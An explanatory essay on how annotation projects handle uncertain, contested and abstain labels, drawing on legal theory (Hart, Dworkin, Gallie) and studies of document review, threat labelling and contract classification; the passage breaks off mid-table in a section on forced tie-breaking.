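# Uncertain, contested and abstain labels in annotation, and how disputed labels are adjudicated

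## Labels, annotators and categories that need judgement

Annotation means assigning labels to cases, such as emails, photographs or social media posts, so that engineers can train or test a classifier, a program that assigns a category to each new case. Spam filters, tumour detectors and content moderation systems commonly start from labels that people assigned. Most annotation projects ask for one answer from a short fixed list, often just yes or no. This causes little trouble for photographs of cats and dogs, but much more for categories such as "unlawful threat", "responsive document" or "civilian", because informed people can look at the same case and disagree, or find that they cannot answer, and the dataset still needs an entry.

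### From labelled cases to a decision

A project starts with written guidelines containing the annotation schema, which lists the labels that annotators (the people doing the labelling) may give, with definitions and rules for use. In a careful project, several annotators label each case independently, which catches slips and exposes unclear guidelines. Training and testing conventionally need one answer per case, so the project reduces the several answers to a reference label, which engineers will treat as correct. The field often calls this label "ground truth", although it depends on the procedure someone chose for producing it.

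Majority vote is the most common such procedure, according to *Perspectives in Play* (2025). The dataset keeps the label that most annotators gave, stored as a 1 or a 0 in a yes-or-no task. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) applies majority vote to the answers of eleven language models because the method is easy to interpret, needs no training data, and has beaten more elaborate statistical models in earlier studies with ten to twenty fairly good annotators. The paper breaks ties alphabetically, which works as a programming convention but has no bearing on which label is correct. Some projects weight each vote by the annotator's estimated reliability, a variant that *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) describes.

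Other projects send disagreements to another person. In *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026), three of the paper's authors, all trained in French civil law, judged whether passages from court decisions applied a given article of law without citing it. Two labelled every case and agreed on 66.6%, and the third decided the 339 on which they disagreed. If only the final label is recorded, readers can't tell whether the first two agreed on it or the third decided it.

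Engineers then train a model on the cases and their reference labels. An algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. For a new case, the model outputs a score, usually between 0 and 1. In the standard set-up that *Perspectives in Play* describes, the score estimates the probability of the majority label. A score of 0.9 for "threat" therefore means an estimated 90% chance that most annotators would choose "threat". It does not mean that 90% of annotators would choose it, or that a court would convict in 90% of such cases.

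The score becomes a decision only when somebody sets a threshold. A moderation system flags a post that scores 0.6 if the threshold is 0.5, but not if it is 0.8. Lowering the threshold catches more real threats but also flags more harmless posts, so whoever sets it chooses which kind of error will be more common. Majority vote is an earlier threshold that gets less attention. It is set at half the annotators, but a project could set it elsewhere. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, point out that if this threshold is low enough, a small number of annotators is enough for a case to count as a violation.

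Behind all this lies an assumption, which Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, write as a formula borrowed from survey research:

Y<sub>ijt</sub> = μ<sub>j</sub> + ε<sub>ijt</sub>

Here Y is the label that annotator *i* gives case *j* on occasion *t*, μ<sub>j</sub> is the one true label of that case, and ε is error. If the formula holds, and annotators make independent errors and are right more than half the time, adding annotators brings the vote closer to the truth. But Chew and colleagues argue that for some tasks the truth term needs a second index, μ<sub>ij</sub>, because each annotator may hold a different and equally defensible view of the case. A vote then measures which view was more common among the people the project hired. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) cites a finding that changing the members of the annotator "jury" altered 14% of toxicity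 classifications. Most tasks probably mix the two situations, but projects usually treat all disagreement as noise, which makes it impossible to tell how much of each a dataset contains.

### Categories that apply a norm

An annotator may mistake a cat for a dog in a blurred photograph, but the animal has a species, and a sharper photograph would normally settle the question. To label a post "unlawful threat", the annotator has to work out what the writer did and then apply a rule containing words like "reasonable" and "serious", which themselves call for judgement. Mistakes in this kind of labelling also affect people.

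Annotators who label threats need to know which legal test to apply, because the same post could count as illegal content for a British platform and fall short of a conviction in Colorado. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court described a "true threat" as a serious expression that the speaker means to commit unlawful violence. That excludes jests and hyperbole, such as telling a friend "I am going to kill you for showing up late". To convict, the state must also prove that the speaker consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take the words as threatening violence. Under the *Illegal Content Judgements Guidance* (2026) from Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, an online service asks whether it has reasonable grounds to infer the conduct and state of mind that make up an offence, and no reasonable grounds to infer a defence. That bar is lower than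 the criminal one, but a threat to take a debtor to court is still most likely lawful. Ofcom concedes that in some cases nobody will ever reach a firm conclusion about the poster's state of mind.

Wrongly labelling a message a threat can deprive someone of their liberty. *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, an Associated Press report (Lurye, 2025), describes a 13-year-old in Tennessee whose friends had teased her about her complexion and called her Mexican. She answered with an offensive joke about killing Mexicans on Thursday. The school's monitoring software flagged it, and police arrested her before the morning was over. Her mother says that officers strip-searched the girl and that she spent the night in a cell. In Lawrence, Kansas, the same software raised more than 1,200 alerts in ten months, and school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues. They also credit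 it with detecting dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, so failing to label a real threat can do harm too. A less visible harm is that people may keep lawful things to themselves for fear that the authorities will misjudge their words, as the Supreme Court noted.

A second example comes from civil litigation, where a party may have to hand over every document that answers the other side's request. Lawyers call such documents responsive. Labelling too few documents responsive keeps evidence from the other side, while labelling too many runs up costs and can expose material that the request never covered. Around 2011 Barnett and Godjevac, in *Faster, better, cheaper legal document review, pipe dream or reality?*, analysed an exercise in which seven teams of attorneys reviewed the same 12,130 sets of emails and attachments, with the same training and coding manual. The teams labelled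 between 23% and 54% of the sets responsive, and all seven agreed on 43% of the sets. The company that commissioned the exercise wanted to pick the best review provider but could not, because it had two law firms' answers to grade the providers against and trusted neither as a standard.

More recent figures are no better. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, re-examined a review of documents from the American opioid litigation. The first-pass reviewers rejected 34% of the documents that a subject-matter expert called responsive, and the expert rejected 61% of those that the reviewers had accepted. Cormack and Grossman conclude only that no single assessor supplies an "infallible ground truth", not that either side did bad work. The study also used a generative AI tool that sorted documents into grades, one of which was "marginal".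 When marginal documents were counted as responsive, the tool found 88% of the documents the expert wanted, but the expert rejected more than two-thirds of those it selected. Leaving the marginal documents out gave a closer match with the expert overall, but Cormack and Grossman see no principled way to choose between the two cut-offs.

The third and most serious example comes from the law of armed conflict, which forbids attacks on civilians except while they take a direct part in the fighting. Suppose an annotator labelling aerial footage sees a man on a roof with a telephone. He may be reporting troop movements or calling his sister. Even with a transcript of the call, lawyers could disagree about whether he was taking a direct part. A wrong label may lead to his death if he is protected, or to the deaths of the people he was watching if he is not.

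Applying a norm also changes the answers that people give. Balagopalan and colleagues tested this with four invented codes, covering office dress, school meals, pets in apartment buildings and online comments. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. One group of online workers saw 2,000 items per code and said which features were present, without knowing of any rule. The researchers then counted an item as a violation if it had any prohibited feature. A second group read the rule and said directly whether each item broke it. In each group, twenty people labelled every item. Although the two methods are logically equivalent, the first produced more violations under all four codes. The average gap per item, in the share of people whose answers implied a violation, was about 10 percentage points for clothing and comments and about 20 for meals and pets. A third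 group looked for features like the first but also knew what setting the judgement was for. Their answers still differed significantly from those of the people who judged violations directly.

The gap carried over into classifiers, and those trained on the feature labels wrongly flagged more items as violations. They lost about as much accuracy as models do when 20 to 40% of the training labels are corrupted. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a judgement could hurt someone. That is plausible, but they did not test it directly, and their participants were paid crowd workers applying toy rules. Moderators who worry about missing a school shooting might lean the other way. It seems safer to apply a narrower conclusion to threats and documents, which is that asking whether a feature is present differs from asking whether an item breaks the rule,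 so labels collected for one question are a poor substitute for labels collected for the other.

More detailed guidelines help only up to a point. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), four annotators per conversation labelled 392 conversations from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests for testing language models, with the full written definitions available. They split two against two on a request for a convincing bomb threat, although the definition's first step required an identifiable real target and the request named none. On a piracy case, three of the four followed the feeling that piracy is not really crime instead of the written definition. Some disagreement is therefore plain error, and it would be a mistake to treat every split as a deep difference of values.

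### Three posts

In an invented example of majority voting, five annotators judge whether each of three posts is an unlawful threat. They may answer "threat", "not" or "cannot decide". The project drops the "cannot decide" answers and takes the majority of the rest.

| | "Threat" | "Not" | "Cannot decide" | "Threat" as share of definite answers | "Threat" as share of all five | Reference label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
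| Post 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% | threat |
| Post 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 60% | 60% | threat |
| Post 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 67% | 40% | threat |

All three posts enter the dataset with the same label. The dataset doesn't record that two annotators disagreed about Post 2, or any reasons they had. Post 3 was labelled a threat on two votes out of five, the same number that was outvoted on Post 2. Because the vote ignores undecided annotators, Post 3 also appears to be a clearer threat than Post 2, at 67% against 60%, even though fewer annotators thought it was one.

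During training, the model gets three identical examples of a threat. During testing, a classifier that outputs "not" for Post 3 is marked wrong, even though three of the five annotators did not call the post a threat. A moderator who later looks up the label cannot tell that Post 1 was easy to label.

"Threat" may still be the right label for Post 3, depending partly on what the label is for. *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026), which covers classifying posts under German defamation law, raises the option of resolving undecided steps in the legal analysis to "punishable", and defends it for a tool that only flags posts for people to review. By that reasoning, a person should review Post 3. The same five answers would be a poor basis for the label if it led directly to a police visit.

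Annotators, engineers and courts have developed methods that keep more of this information or act on it. Much of the measured evidence on how well these methods work comes from medicine and forensic science.

- An uncertain class is a label in the schema for cases that annotators could not place in either main category, as two of the five could not with Post 3.
- Abstention means that an annotator gives no substantive label, for whatever reason.
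- A confidence rating records how sure the annotator was, and is worth having only if it is calibrated, meaning that stated confidence matches the share of answers that prove right.
- A response set lists every label that the annotator considers reasonable for the case, instead of the single one picked.
- Adjudication is a further step that settles cases on which the first annotators disagreed or gave no answer.
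- Legal default rules, such as the burden of proof, fix the outcome when a decision-maker cannot tell which side is right.
- Recorded dissent keeps the minority labels in the dataset beside the final one, where possible with reasons.
- A soft label stores a probability for each category, so that Post 2 becomes 60% threat and 40% not.
- A reject option lets a classifier give no prediction on a case.
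- Deferral passes a case from the classifier to a person, who decides it.
- Scoring rules for answers such as "inconclusive" determine whether a non-answer counts as right, wrong or neither, and they usually need a figure for coverage beside them: the share of cases that got a definite answer at all.

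## Four reasons a case resists a yes-or-no label

When two annotators give a post opposite labels, they may lack a fact, find the rule unclear or disagree about what matters most, or one of them may have misread the post. The dataset shows one "threat" and one "not" in all four cases, but the remedies differ. Someone has to find the missing facts, or someone with authority has to rewrite the unclear rule. A second reading corrects a misreading but is unlikely to settle a disagreement about what matters most.

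### Three tests for four conditions

An annotator has made a mistake if the guidelines and the available facts settle the case and she gave the wrong label. She may have skimmed the post, clicked the wrong button or forgotten an instruction. A careful second look, by her or a colleague, corrects the mistake.

Evidence is missing when the rule is clear enough but applying it depends on a fact the annotator doesn't have. In *No Right Answer?*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1978) mentions Richard III, who either murdered the princes or did not, though historians still argue about which. More facts would settle such a case, even if nobody ever finds them.

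A rule is vague if its wording doesn't settle the label even when annotators have all the facts. The case is then indeterminate, and only a clearer rule would settle it.

Values conflict when annotators know the facts and understand the rule but give different weight to the relevant factors. If both sides can defend their reasons, the case is contested.

| | Would a second careful look settle it? | Would more facts? | Would a clearer rule? |
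|---|---|---|---|
| Error | yes | not needed | not needed |
| Missing evidence | no | yes | no |
| Vague rule | no | no | yes |
| Conflicting values | no | no | only by picking a side |

The clearer-rule test needs care, because a blunt enough rule can settle any disagreement over labels. The annotators' reaction to the new rule shows why they disagreed. Suppose the project lead announces that emails about where to store contracts count as emails about keeping documents. If the annotators accept this and relabel, the old rule was vague. If they object to the new wording for the same reasons they gave for their labels, their values differ, and the project lead has only picked a side.

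It makes sense to start with a second look, since it takes little effort. The conditions also overlap, and settling one can expose another. In the aerial footage example, a second look at the man on the roof with a telephone might show that he is holding a radio, so that one annotator was mistaken. If it is a telephone, the annotators need to know what he said, and a transcript of small talk with his sister would settle the label. But suppose he told her which road the soldiers were on, so that she could avoid it, and knew that her husband was a fighter. The annotators now have the facts, and the label depends on how broadly they interpret "direct part in the fighting". An official definition might help, unless lawyers who worry most about bystanders and lawyers who worry most about the soldiers disagree about the definition. An annotator might mark the man "uncertain" at the start for lack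 of a transcript or at the end for lack of a legal ruling, and the project can't tell which from the mark alone.

Threats can be hard to label for the same reasons. In an invented example, a man who has lost his housing benefit writes to the official responsible, "People like you end up in the river." If the line comes from a song he has quoted all week, an annotator who saw only this message lacked the evidence to judge it. If the guidelines don't cover predictions of harm, adding a sentence about them may settle the label. But more guidance won't resolve the disagreement if two annotators know about the song and apply the same legal test, but one is more concerned about the official who opens the message and the other about people's freedom to be furious with officials.

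### Hart's vehicle in the park

The standard example of a vague rule comes from a lecture by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958). Hart imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates, a toy car or an aeroplane. Hart argued that general words have a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of debatable cases, which share some features with the standard case and lack others. He called this feature of rules "open texture" in his later book *The Concept of Law*. Bix (1991) traces the idea to the philosophers Waismann and Wittgenstein.

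Better drafting can shrink a rule's penumbra of debatable cases but can't remove it, because people keep inventing things that the drafters never considered. Someone then has to decide cases that the rule doesn't settle. "Fact situations do not await us neatly labeled," Hart wrote, and whoever classifies them has to take responsibility for the practical consequences. He thought that some of these decisions are better than others, and that a decision can be sound without following logically from the rule.

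Annotation guidelines have the same weakness, because new slang creates cases they don't clearly settle, as the electric scooter did for park rules. If the schema forces a choice, each annotator who meets a penumbral case sets a small piece of policy alone, and usually nobody notices. On Hart's view, it would be better if annotators could flag such cases, a designated person decided them, and each decision was added to the guidelines so that later annotators treat similar cases the same way.

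Hart's critic Lon Fuller thought that even the core was less secure than this. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, recounts his counterexample of a truck in perfect working order that stands in the park as a memorial. In ordinary speech the truck is obviously a vehicle, but Fuller argued that nobody could tell whether the rule covered it without asking what the rule was for. An annotator can face the same problem with an email that quotes an unmistakable death threat in order to report it to the police. Guidelines that state the category's purpose as well as its definition help in such cases, though annotators may then disagree about the purpose.

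### Dworkin's reply

Dworkin thought that people give up on right answers too quickly. He imagined a statute that makes "sacrilegious contracts" invalid, and two men, Tom and Tim, who sign a contract on a Sunday. The public is deeply divided over whether that is sacrilegious. Few of the legislators had the question in mind when they voted, and they are now evenly split on it. Tom sues to enforce the contract, and Dworkin maintained that there may well be a right answer as to whether it is valid.

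Dworkin separated two claims that his opponents tended to confuse. The first is that a third status lies between "valid" and "invalid", as middle age lies between youth and old age. Dworkin replied that lawyers recognise no such status and treat "not valid" as the plain denial of "valid", though a legislature could create one. It might make contracts between people over 21 valid and contracts with anyone under 16 invalid, and call those in between "inchoate", leaving judges free to enforce them or not. The second claim is that there are only two possibilities but sometimes neither is true, as when someone is on the very border of middle age and it would be a mistake either to call him middle-aged or to deny it.

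An "uncertain" label can cause the same confusion. It can stand for a middle category, such as slightly relevant documents, or it can mean that the annotator couldn't decide between two categories with nothing between them. If the guidelines don't specify which, some annotators will use it for slightly relevant documents and others for their own doubts, and nobody can tell the two uses apart afterwards.

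Dworkin answered the argument from vagueness by pointing out that a statute's wording is only one of the things that fix its legal effect. Courts also have rules for interpreting unclear words. Under one possible rule, which he didn't recommend, a vague statute changes the law only in cases its wording indisputably covers. Tom's contract would then stand, however vague "sacrilegious" may be. Annotation projects do something similar when they tell annotators to choose "not a threat" if in doubt. But people can also be unsure whether a case is in doubt. Dworkin had a logical answer to this objection but conceded in a footnote that someone applying such a rule could still be stuck in practice. That practical difficulty is what matters for a labelling project. A default label makes annotators decide whether a case is clearly a threat rather than whether it is a threat, which may reduce disputes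 but won't eliminate them.

Endicott (1997), in *The Use of Vague Language in Law and Adjudication*, argues that other legal resources cannot always make up for vague words, and that vagueness leaves some legal requirements indeterminate, though not all. He suggests more tentatively that such cases are not marginal. Dworkin's one-right-answer thesis is still disputed. Guest (2016) defends it in *Dworkin's 'one-right-answer' thesis*, while Oxford Faculty of Law Blogs' *Deconstructing Dworkin's 'One-Right-Answer' Thesis* attacks Dworkin's logical argument.

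Dworkin allowed that a legal question might have no right answer, and his explanation is useful to anyone writing guidelines. He imagined scholars discussing Dickens's character David Copperfield as if he were a real person. If they may assert only what Dickens wrote or what follows from it, many questions about David have no answer. If they may also assert whatever best explains the rest of the story, most questions have an answer, though the scholars will often disagree about it. Even then, the question of whether David had type-A blood has no answer, because nothing in the novel bears on it. Such gaps are more common in short novels than in long ones. By the same reasoning, Dworkin thought that ties between opposing answers were possible in a legal system with few settled rules, but extremely rare in one as developed as the American or the British.

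A labelling project with ten pages of guidelines is much closer to the short novel, so Dworkin's optimism about mature legal systems mostly doesn't apply to it unless annotators may also draw on the law behind the guidelines. The project also has to tell annotators whether to apply only the written text or to reason from earlier decisions too. An annotator who applies only the text will leave some cases undecided that a colleague who uses earlier decisions labels with confidence. If annotators are meant to look for the best answer, their disagreement is a reason to compare arguments and re-examine the case. An "uncertain" label then shows that they haven't settled the case yet, rather than that it has no answer.

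### Gallie's champions

The philosopher W. B. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, described disputes that no argument can resolve, even though both sides support their positions with respectable arguments and evidence. He thought that art, democracy and the Christian tradition gave rise to such disputes, and he used an invented sport to explain how.

Several teams play a bowling game like skittles, with no points, season or official judges. The champions are whichever team plays best. One team concentrates on speed, while others concentrate on direction, height, swerve or spin. Each team has supporters who call it "the champions" and try to win over the rest, which also involves arguing about what counts as playing well. At any time, everyone can see which team has the largest and loudest following, but the other teams' supporters don't conclude that it plays best.

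A majority vote on a contested label likewise finds only the team with the most supporters.

Gallie set five conditions for an essentially contested concept. It must credit someone with a valued achievement. The achievement must be complex, people must be able to rank its parts in different orders of importance, and it must be open to unpredictable change. Finally, each side must know that others contest its use of the concept, and must have some appreciation of their criteria. Gallie also considered the objection that such disputes are muddles in which one word covers two different concepts. He replied that the rival teams in his sporting example all model their play on the same admired team or tradition of teams, and differ over which of its qualities matter most.

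The objection matters during annotation because such confusion is common and easy to fix. If one annotator applies the criminal test from Colorado and another applies the lower bar that British platforms use, they are labelling two different categories, not disagreeing about values. The project can resolve this by asking a separate question about each category.

Few legal categories meet all of Gallie's conditions. "Responsive document" and "unlawful threat" don't name achievements, and a court can impose an answer, which nobody could do for the bowling teams in his example. His account of how the disagreement arises still fits, because people have to weigh several things at once when they apply words such as "reasonable" and "serious". His last condition also suggests a practical check, asking each annotator for the other side's best reason. The case is probably contested if an annotator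 can give that reason and still disagrees, but an answer like "I hadn't noticed that" probably points to an error. For contested cases, Gallie's account is a reason to keep both labels and the reasons for each, since a single winning label would hide a dispute that is likely to return with the next case.

### Does disagreement show that there is no correct label?

People who have seen how often trained reviewers disagree sometimes draw a sweeping conclusion, which runs roughly as follows.

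1. Trained reviewers with the same documents and the same instructions often give opposite labels.
2. If a document had a correct label, trained reviewers would find it and so agree.
3. The documents on which they disagree therefore have no correct label.
4. Without correct labels there is no standard for measuring anyone's accuracy.

Barnett and Godjevac came close to this view after studying the seven teams that reviewed the same emails. On average, two teams agreed on 75% of the sets, with individual pairs ranging from 66% to 85%. The teams were unanimous far more often than guessing would explain, since seven coin tosses all match less than 2% of the time. Barnett and Godjevac argue that relevance is a matter of degree, so a yes-or-no label forces each reviewer to choose a cut-off, and reviewers choose different ones. They thought aligning those cut-offs would take more quality control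 than any client could afford. They did not accept the fourth step, however, because they thought an expert who knows the case and reads a small number of documents does provide a gold standard.

*Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review* (Grossman and Cormack, 2012) uses a puzzle to challenge the argument's second premise, which is its weak point. Grossman and Cormack drew 25 letter T's and asked eleven people to pick out those that were taller than they were wide, without using a ruler. The players were well-known lawyers and judges in electronic evidence, a professor, and Grossman herself. The height and width of every T differed by more than 5%, so a ruler would have shown which was greater. The players produced nine different sets of answers. The most accurate player got 96% of the T's right, and the least accurate 48%. Two players agreed on every T because neither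 had marked any as taller, and both were wrong about nine of the 25.

The game shows that people can disagree widely about a question that has a definite answer, and that perfect agreement doesn't guarantee a correct one. Grossman and Cormack acknowledge that it can't show that document review is like measuring T's, so they examined real disagreements between lawyers to make that case.

### The TREC appeals

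The disagreements came from the 2009 Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), where research teams tested their search methods on a shared collection of documents. The organisers wrote seven mock requests for documents, and for each one a senior lawyer wrote guidelines on what counted as responsive. Law students and contract attorneys then labelled about 7,000 documents per request. The research teams, whose results would be graded against these labels, could appeal any they thought were wrong. The senior lawyer ruled on every appeal, and all other labels were left unchanged.

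The teams appealed about 5% of the labels and won 89% of those appeals. *Inconsistent Assessment of Responsiveness in E-Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011), an earlier version of the study, reports success rates of 93% for appeals against "responsive" labels and 83% for appeals against "non-responsive" ones.

Grossman and Cormack wanted to know whether the reversals corrected mistakes or replaced one reasonable opinion with another. For each request they sampled up to fifty reversals in each direction, for a total of just over 600 documents. One of the two researchers read each document against the guidelines and judged it clearly responsive, clearly non-responsive or "arguable", meaning that informed, reasonable people might disagree. They had expected most of the documents to be arguable.

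| First label | Documents | Reversed by the senior lawyer | Sampled reversals: lawyer clearly right | Arguable | Lawyer clearly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsive | 5,386 | 1,552 (28.8%) | 89% | 3% | 8% |
| Non-responsive | 41,913 | 1,100 (2.6%) | 88% | 8% | 4% |

In each direction, fewer than one in ten of the sampled reversals were arguable. Most were plain mistakes by the first reviewer. One reviewer labelled an email non-responsive even though its writer planned to be "shredding" until 11 a.m. and the request covered the destruction of documents. Another labelled an email responsive even though it used "rip it to shreds" as a figure of speech.

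The senior lawyers reversed only 2.6% of the "non-responsive" labels (see the table), but there were so many of these labels that the reversals added 1,100 documents to the responsive set, 22% of its final total. Reversal rates also varied widely by request. The senior lawyers overturned 60% of the "responsive" labels for a request about a type of commodity deal, but only 2.5% for one about fantasy football. Technical difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because the rate for a request about an accounting standard was under 7%.

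Arguable documents matter most for a labelling scheme. One email discussed deleting redundant copies of some credit approval lists, which raised the question of whether throwing away a spare copy counts as destroying a document. The first reviewer labelled the email responsive. Grossman, the senior lawyer for that request, reversed the label on appeal, and Cormack later called it arguable. When Grossman saw the email again, without being told anyone's earlier label, she called it responsive. A leading expert looked carefully twice and gave different answers, which suggests that the rule was vague, not that she slipped. One line in the guidelines about spare copies would probably have settled the question.

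Another email joked that the recipient probably watched "that manly Monday night Football". To remove doubt, the guidelines excluded jokes about football unless they referred to a specific player, team or game, but this rule made it unclear how to label the email.

Grossman re-examined ten documents in this way, all ones where Cormack had disagreed with her or found the answer arguable. She repeated her original ruling on five, reversed it on three and called two arguable. These were the hardest documents in the sample, so the result is weak evidence of her general reliability. But it suggests that when a schema has only two labels, an expert may give a hard case a firm-looking answer and later change it.

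### How far the finding reaches

The study gives good grounds for rejecting the second premise, at least for document requests with detailed guidelines. Its figure for arguable documents is less trustworthy because Grossman and Cormack judged arguability themselves, with one person reading each document, and they describe only the recheck of ten documents as blind. Both had taken part in the 2009 exercise, and they acknowledge that their judgements are debatable. They published the documents so that others could check those judgements.

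The way documents were selected for the sample would tend to favour obvious mistakes over finely balanced cases. A research team has most reason to appeal when it expects to win, and the sample contained only successful appeals, so it left out disputed documents on which the senior lawyer upheld the first label. Grossman and Cormack argue instead that each step of the selection favoured controversial documents, which would make their finding stronger.

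Later work by the two and Irish colleagues fits their conclusion less well. *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project* (Harbison, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) reports on experienced barristers reviewing documents for a lawsuit worth about a billion dollars. The barristers worked in pairs from the same briefings, and agreement within a pair ranged from 56% to 97%, depending on the category. In one group of four, a reviewer was still marking 86% of his documents relevant after the other three had dropped to 3% and finished. Some such reviewers were in error because they had lost track of the criterion, but Harbison and colleagues write that in many cases the outlier was not strictly wrong and had come to understand relevance differently.

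They also gave some pairs a four-step scale: strongly agree, agree, unsure and not relevant. In one category, the two reviewers differed on 740 of 2,396 documents. In 480 of those disagreements, one reviewer called the document relevant and the other called it not relevant. "Unsure" appeared in only 71 of the 740, so an uncertain class would have caught few of these disputes. In another category, however, "unsure" appeared in 325 of 813 disagreements, so the option can still be useful.

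Harbison and colleagues doubt that a gold standard of relevance exists. Their paper doesn't overturn the earlier result, because they counted disagreements and described reviewers' habits but didn't go through a sample of disputed documents to decide who was right. Together, the two studies suggest that a careful reader with the guidelines can resolve many disputes as errors, but that some reviewers apply a different reading of the rule for weeks. Someone spot-checking single documents could easily mistake the second problem for a series of careless errors.

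The remaining cases are truly arguable, and the argument that they have no correct label depends on a stronger premise, which Dworkin called the demonstrability thesis. According to this thesis, a statement can't be true if a rational person could still reject it once all the physical and psychological facts are known. Anyone who thinks that such facts are the only facts will accept the thesis, but Dworkin didn't. If slavery is unjust, and not merely unpopular, then some statements are true even though no experiment can make everyone accept them. An annotation project doesn't have to settle that question. It can record that informed people disagreed after checking the facts and the rule, without declaring that there was no right answer.

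Threats and civilian status also differ from the TREC requests in who has the authority to define the category. At TREC, the person who ruled on the appeals had also defined the category, so a reviewer who departed from her guidelines was wrong under the rules of the exercise. Legislatures and courts have similar authority over "unlawful threat", but they use it slowly, and appeal judges disagree with one another. For a category such as "offensive" or "unfair", nobody has that authority unless the project appoints someone. A project can still find slips in such labels by asking people to look again, but slips could account for a much smaller share of disputes than at TREC. Neither of these studies measured that share.

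## Uncertain classes and what forced answers hide

An annotator may reread a post, check the guidelines and still be unable to choose between "threat" and "not a threat". If the schema has only those two labels, she picks one, and nobody can later tell it from a label she was sure of. A project can instead add a single "unsure" label, several labels for different kinds of doubt, or intermediate labels such as "probably a threat". It can also let her tick every label she considers reasonable.

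### What each design records

Suppose three annotators have doubts about the river letter to the housing official. One lacks context, one finds that the guidelines don't cover predictions of harm, and one sees good reasons on both sides. If there is only a single "unsure" label, all three choose it, and the project lead learns only that someone should look at the letter again.

An "unsure" label also depends on annotators noticing their doubts. People who misread a post usually feel sure of their answer, and both sides in a dispute over values may feel sure too. That could be why "unsure" appeared in fewer than a tenth of the barristers' disagreements in one category that Harbison and colleagues studied.

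Separate labels for each reason would distinguish the three annotators. The first would choose "not enough information", the second "rule unclear" and the third "both answers reasonable". *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (2024) distinguishes the first two reasons, contrasting an instruction that lacks context with a poorly defined concept such as "stereotype". These labels work only if annotators correctly identify the reason for their doubt, which is sometimes hard. An annotator may blame the rule because she missed the paragraph that covers her case. She may also have two doubts at once, so it makes sense to let her choose more than one reason.

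A graded middle is the easiest design to misread, because annotators may use it either for a middle category or for their own doubts. A clear example is the Fanaroff-Riley scheme for radio galaxies, which Walls, Barry and colleagues (2026) describe in *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification*. The scheme originally divided the distance between a galaxy's brightest regions by its total extent, and put results below 0.5 in class I and the rest in class II. Astronomers now mostly classify by eye, since the measured ratio varies with the telescope. They call a galaxy a hybrid if it has class I features on one side and class II features on the other. An astronomer can be certain that a galaxy is a hybrid, but she can also be unsure about a faint image of an ordinary galaxy, which she can't view from another angle. Using a single middle label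 for both cases would make any count of hybrids unreliable.

The last design asks the annotator for a response set rather than asking whether she is unsure. A lawyer may be confident that the letter is a threat and still tick both boxes because she thinks a competent colleague could defend the opposite answer. Response sets therefore pick up some contested cases that an "unsure" label misses. They don't show why both answers seemed reasonable, and they miss disputes where each side considers the other plainly wrong.

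| Design | What it picks up | What it mixes together | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One "unsure" label | Doubts that the annotator notices | Missing evidence, vague rules, conflicting values | Errors, and disputes between confident annotators |
| Separate labels for separate reasons | The kind of doubt, which points to a remedy | Little, if annotators diagnose their doubts correctly | Errors, and disputes between confident annotators |
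| Graded middle | Degree | All three kinds of doubt, and mild cases that nobody doubts | Errors, and disputes between confident annotators |
| Response set | Which labels remain open | The reasons they remain open | Errors, and disputes in which each side rejects the other's answer |

None of the designs detects errors, so a project still needs second readings. Disagreements between confident annotators show up only when several people label the same case and someone compares their answers.

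### CLAUDETTE's "potentially unfair"

The "potentially unfair" label in CLAUDETTE, a system for finding unfair terms in online consumer contracts, has several meanings. Lippi and colleagues (2019), who developed the system, labelled clauses in fifty terms of service under eight headings and graded them as clearly fair, potentially unfair or clearly unfair under European consumer law. Under some headings, the clearly fair and clearly unfair grades were well defined. For example, a clause that let consumers sue where they lived was clearly fair, and one that sent them to a court in another city or country was clearly unfair.

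The middle grade, "potentially unfair", meant different things for different types of clause. Lippi and colleagues gave it to every clause that binds people to a contract merely because they use a website, since there was a good argument against such clauses but the European Court of Justice had never ruled on one. For content removal, it marked the milder clauses, which set conditions for removing a user's content. Clauses that let the company remove anything at its full discretion were graded clearly unfair. A clause choosing a law other than that of the consumer's home country was also potentially unfair. Whether such a clause harms anyone depends on how much protection the consumer would lose, which can't be determined from the contract alone.

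When they trained classifiers, Lippi and colleagues merged the potentially unfair clauses with the clearly unfair ones. That suits a tool that points people to clauses worth checking. It would badly mislead anyone who treated the flagged clauses as a count of unlawful ones. The headings preserve some of what the grade loses, since every potentially unfair clause about consent through use is there for the same reason. But a classifier trained on the merged class never learns to tell an untested legal argument from a settled one. (How training can make use of uncertain labels is a separate problem.)

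### How people break ties

If a schema offers no middle option, annotators who find both answers reasonable have to pick one. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical model of how they choose. The paper is about "judge" systems (language models that rate other models' outputs) and the human ratings engineers use to check them, but the model applies equally well to people labelling threats.

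On a yes-or-no question, an annotator can find only "yes" reasonable, only "no", or both. Let θ be the list of shares of annotators in these three groups, and let F be a table giving the chance that a member of each group answers "yes" or "no" when forced to choose. The forced answers, O, are then

O = Fθ

Suppose 40% of annotators find only "yes" reasonable, 20% find only "no" reasonable, and 40% find both reasonable. If they must all pick one answer, the result depends on how the third group chooses.

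| | Only "yes" (40% of annotators) | Only "no" (20%) | Both (40%) | Forced result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
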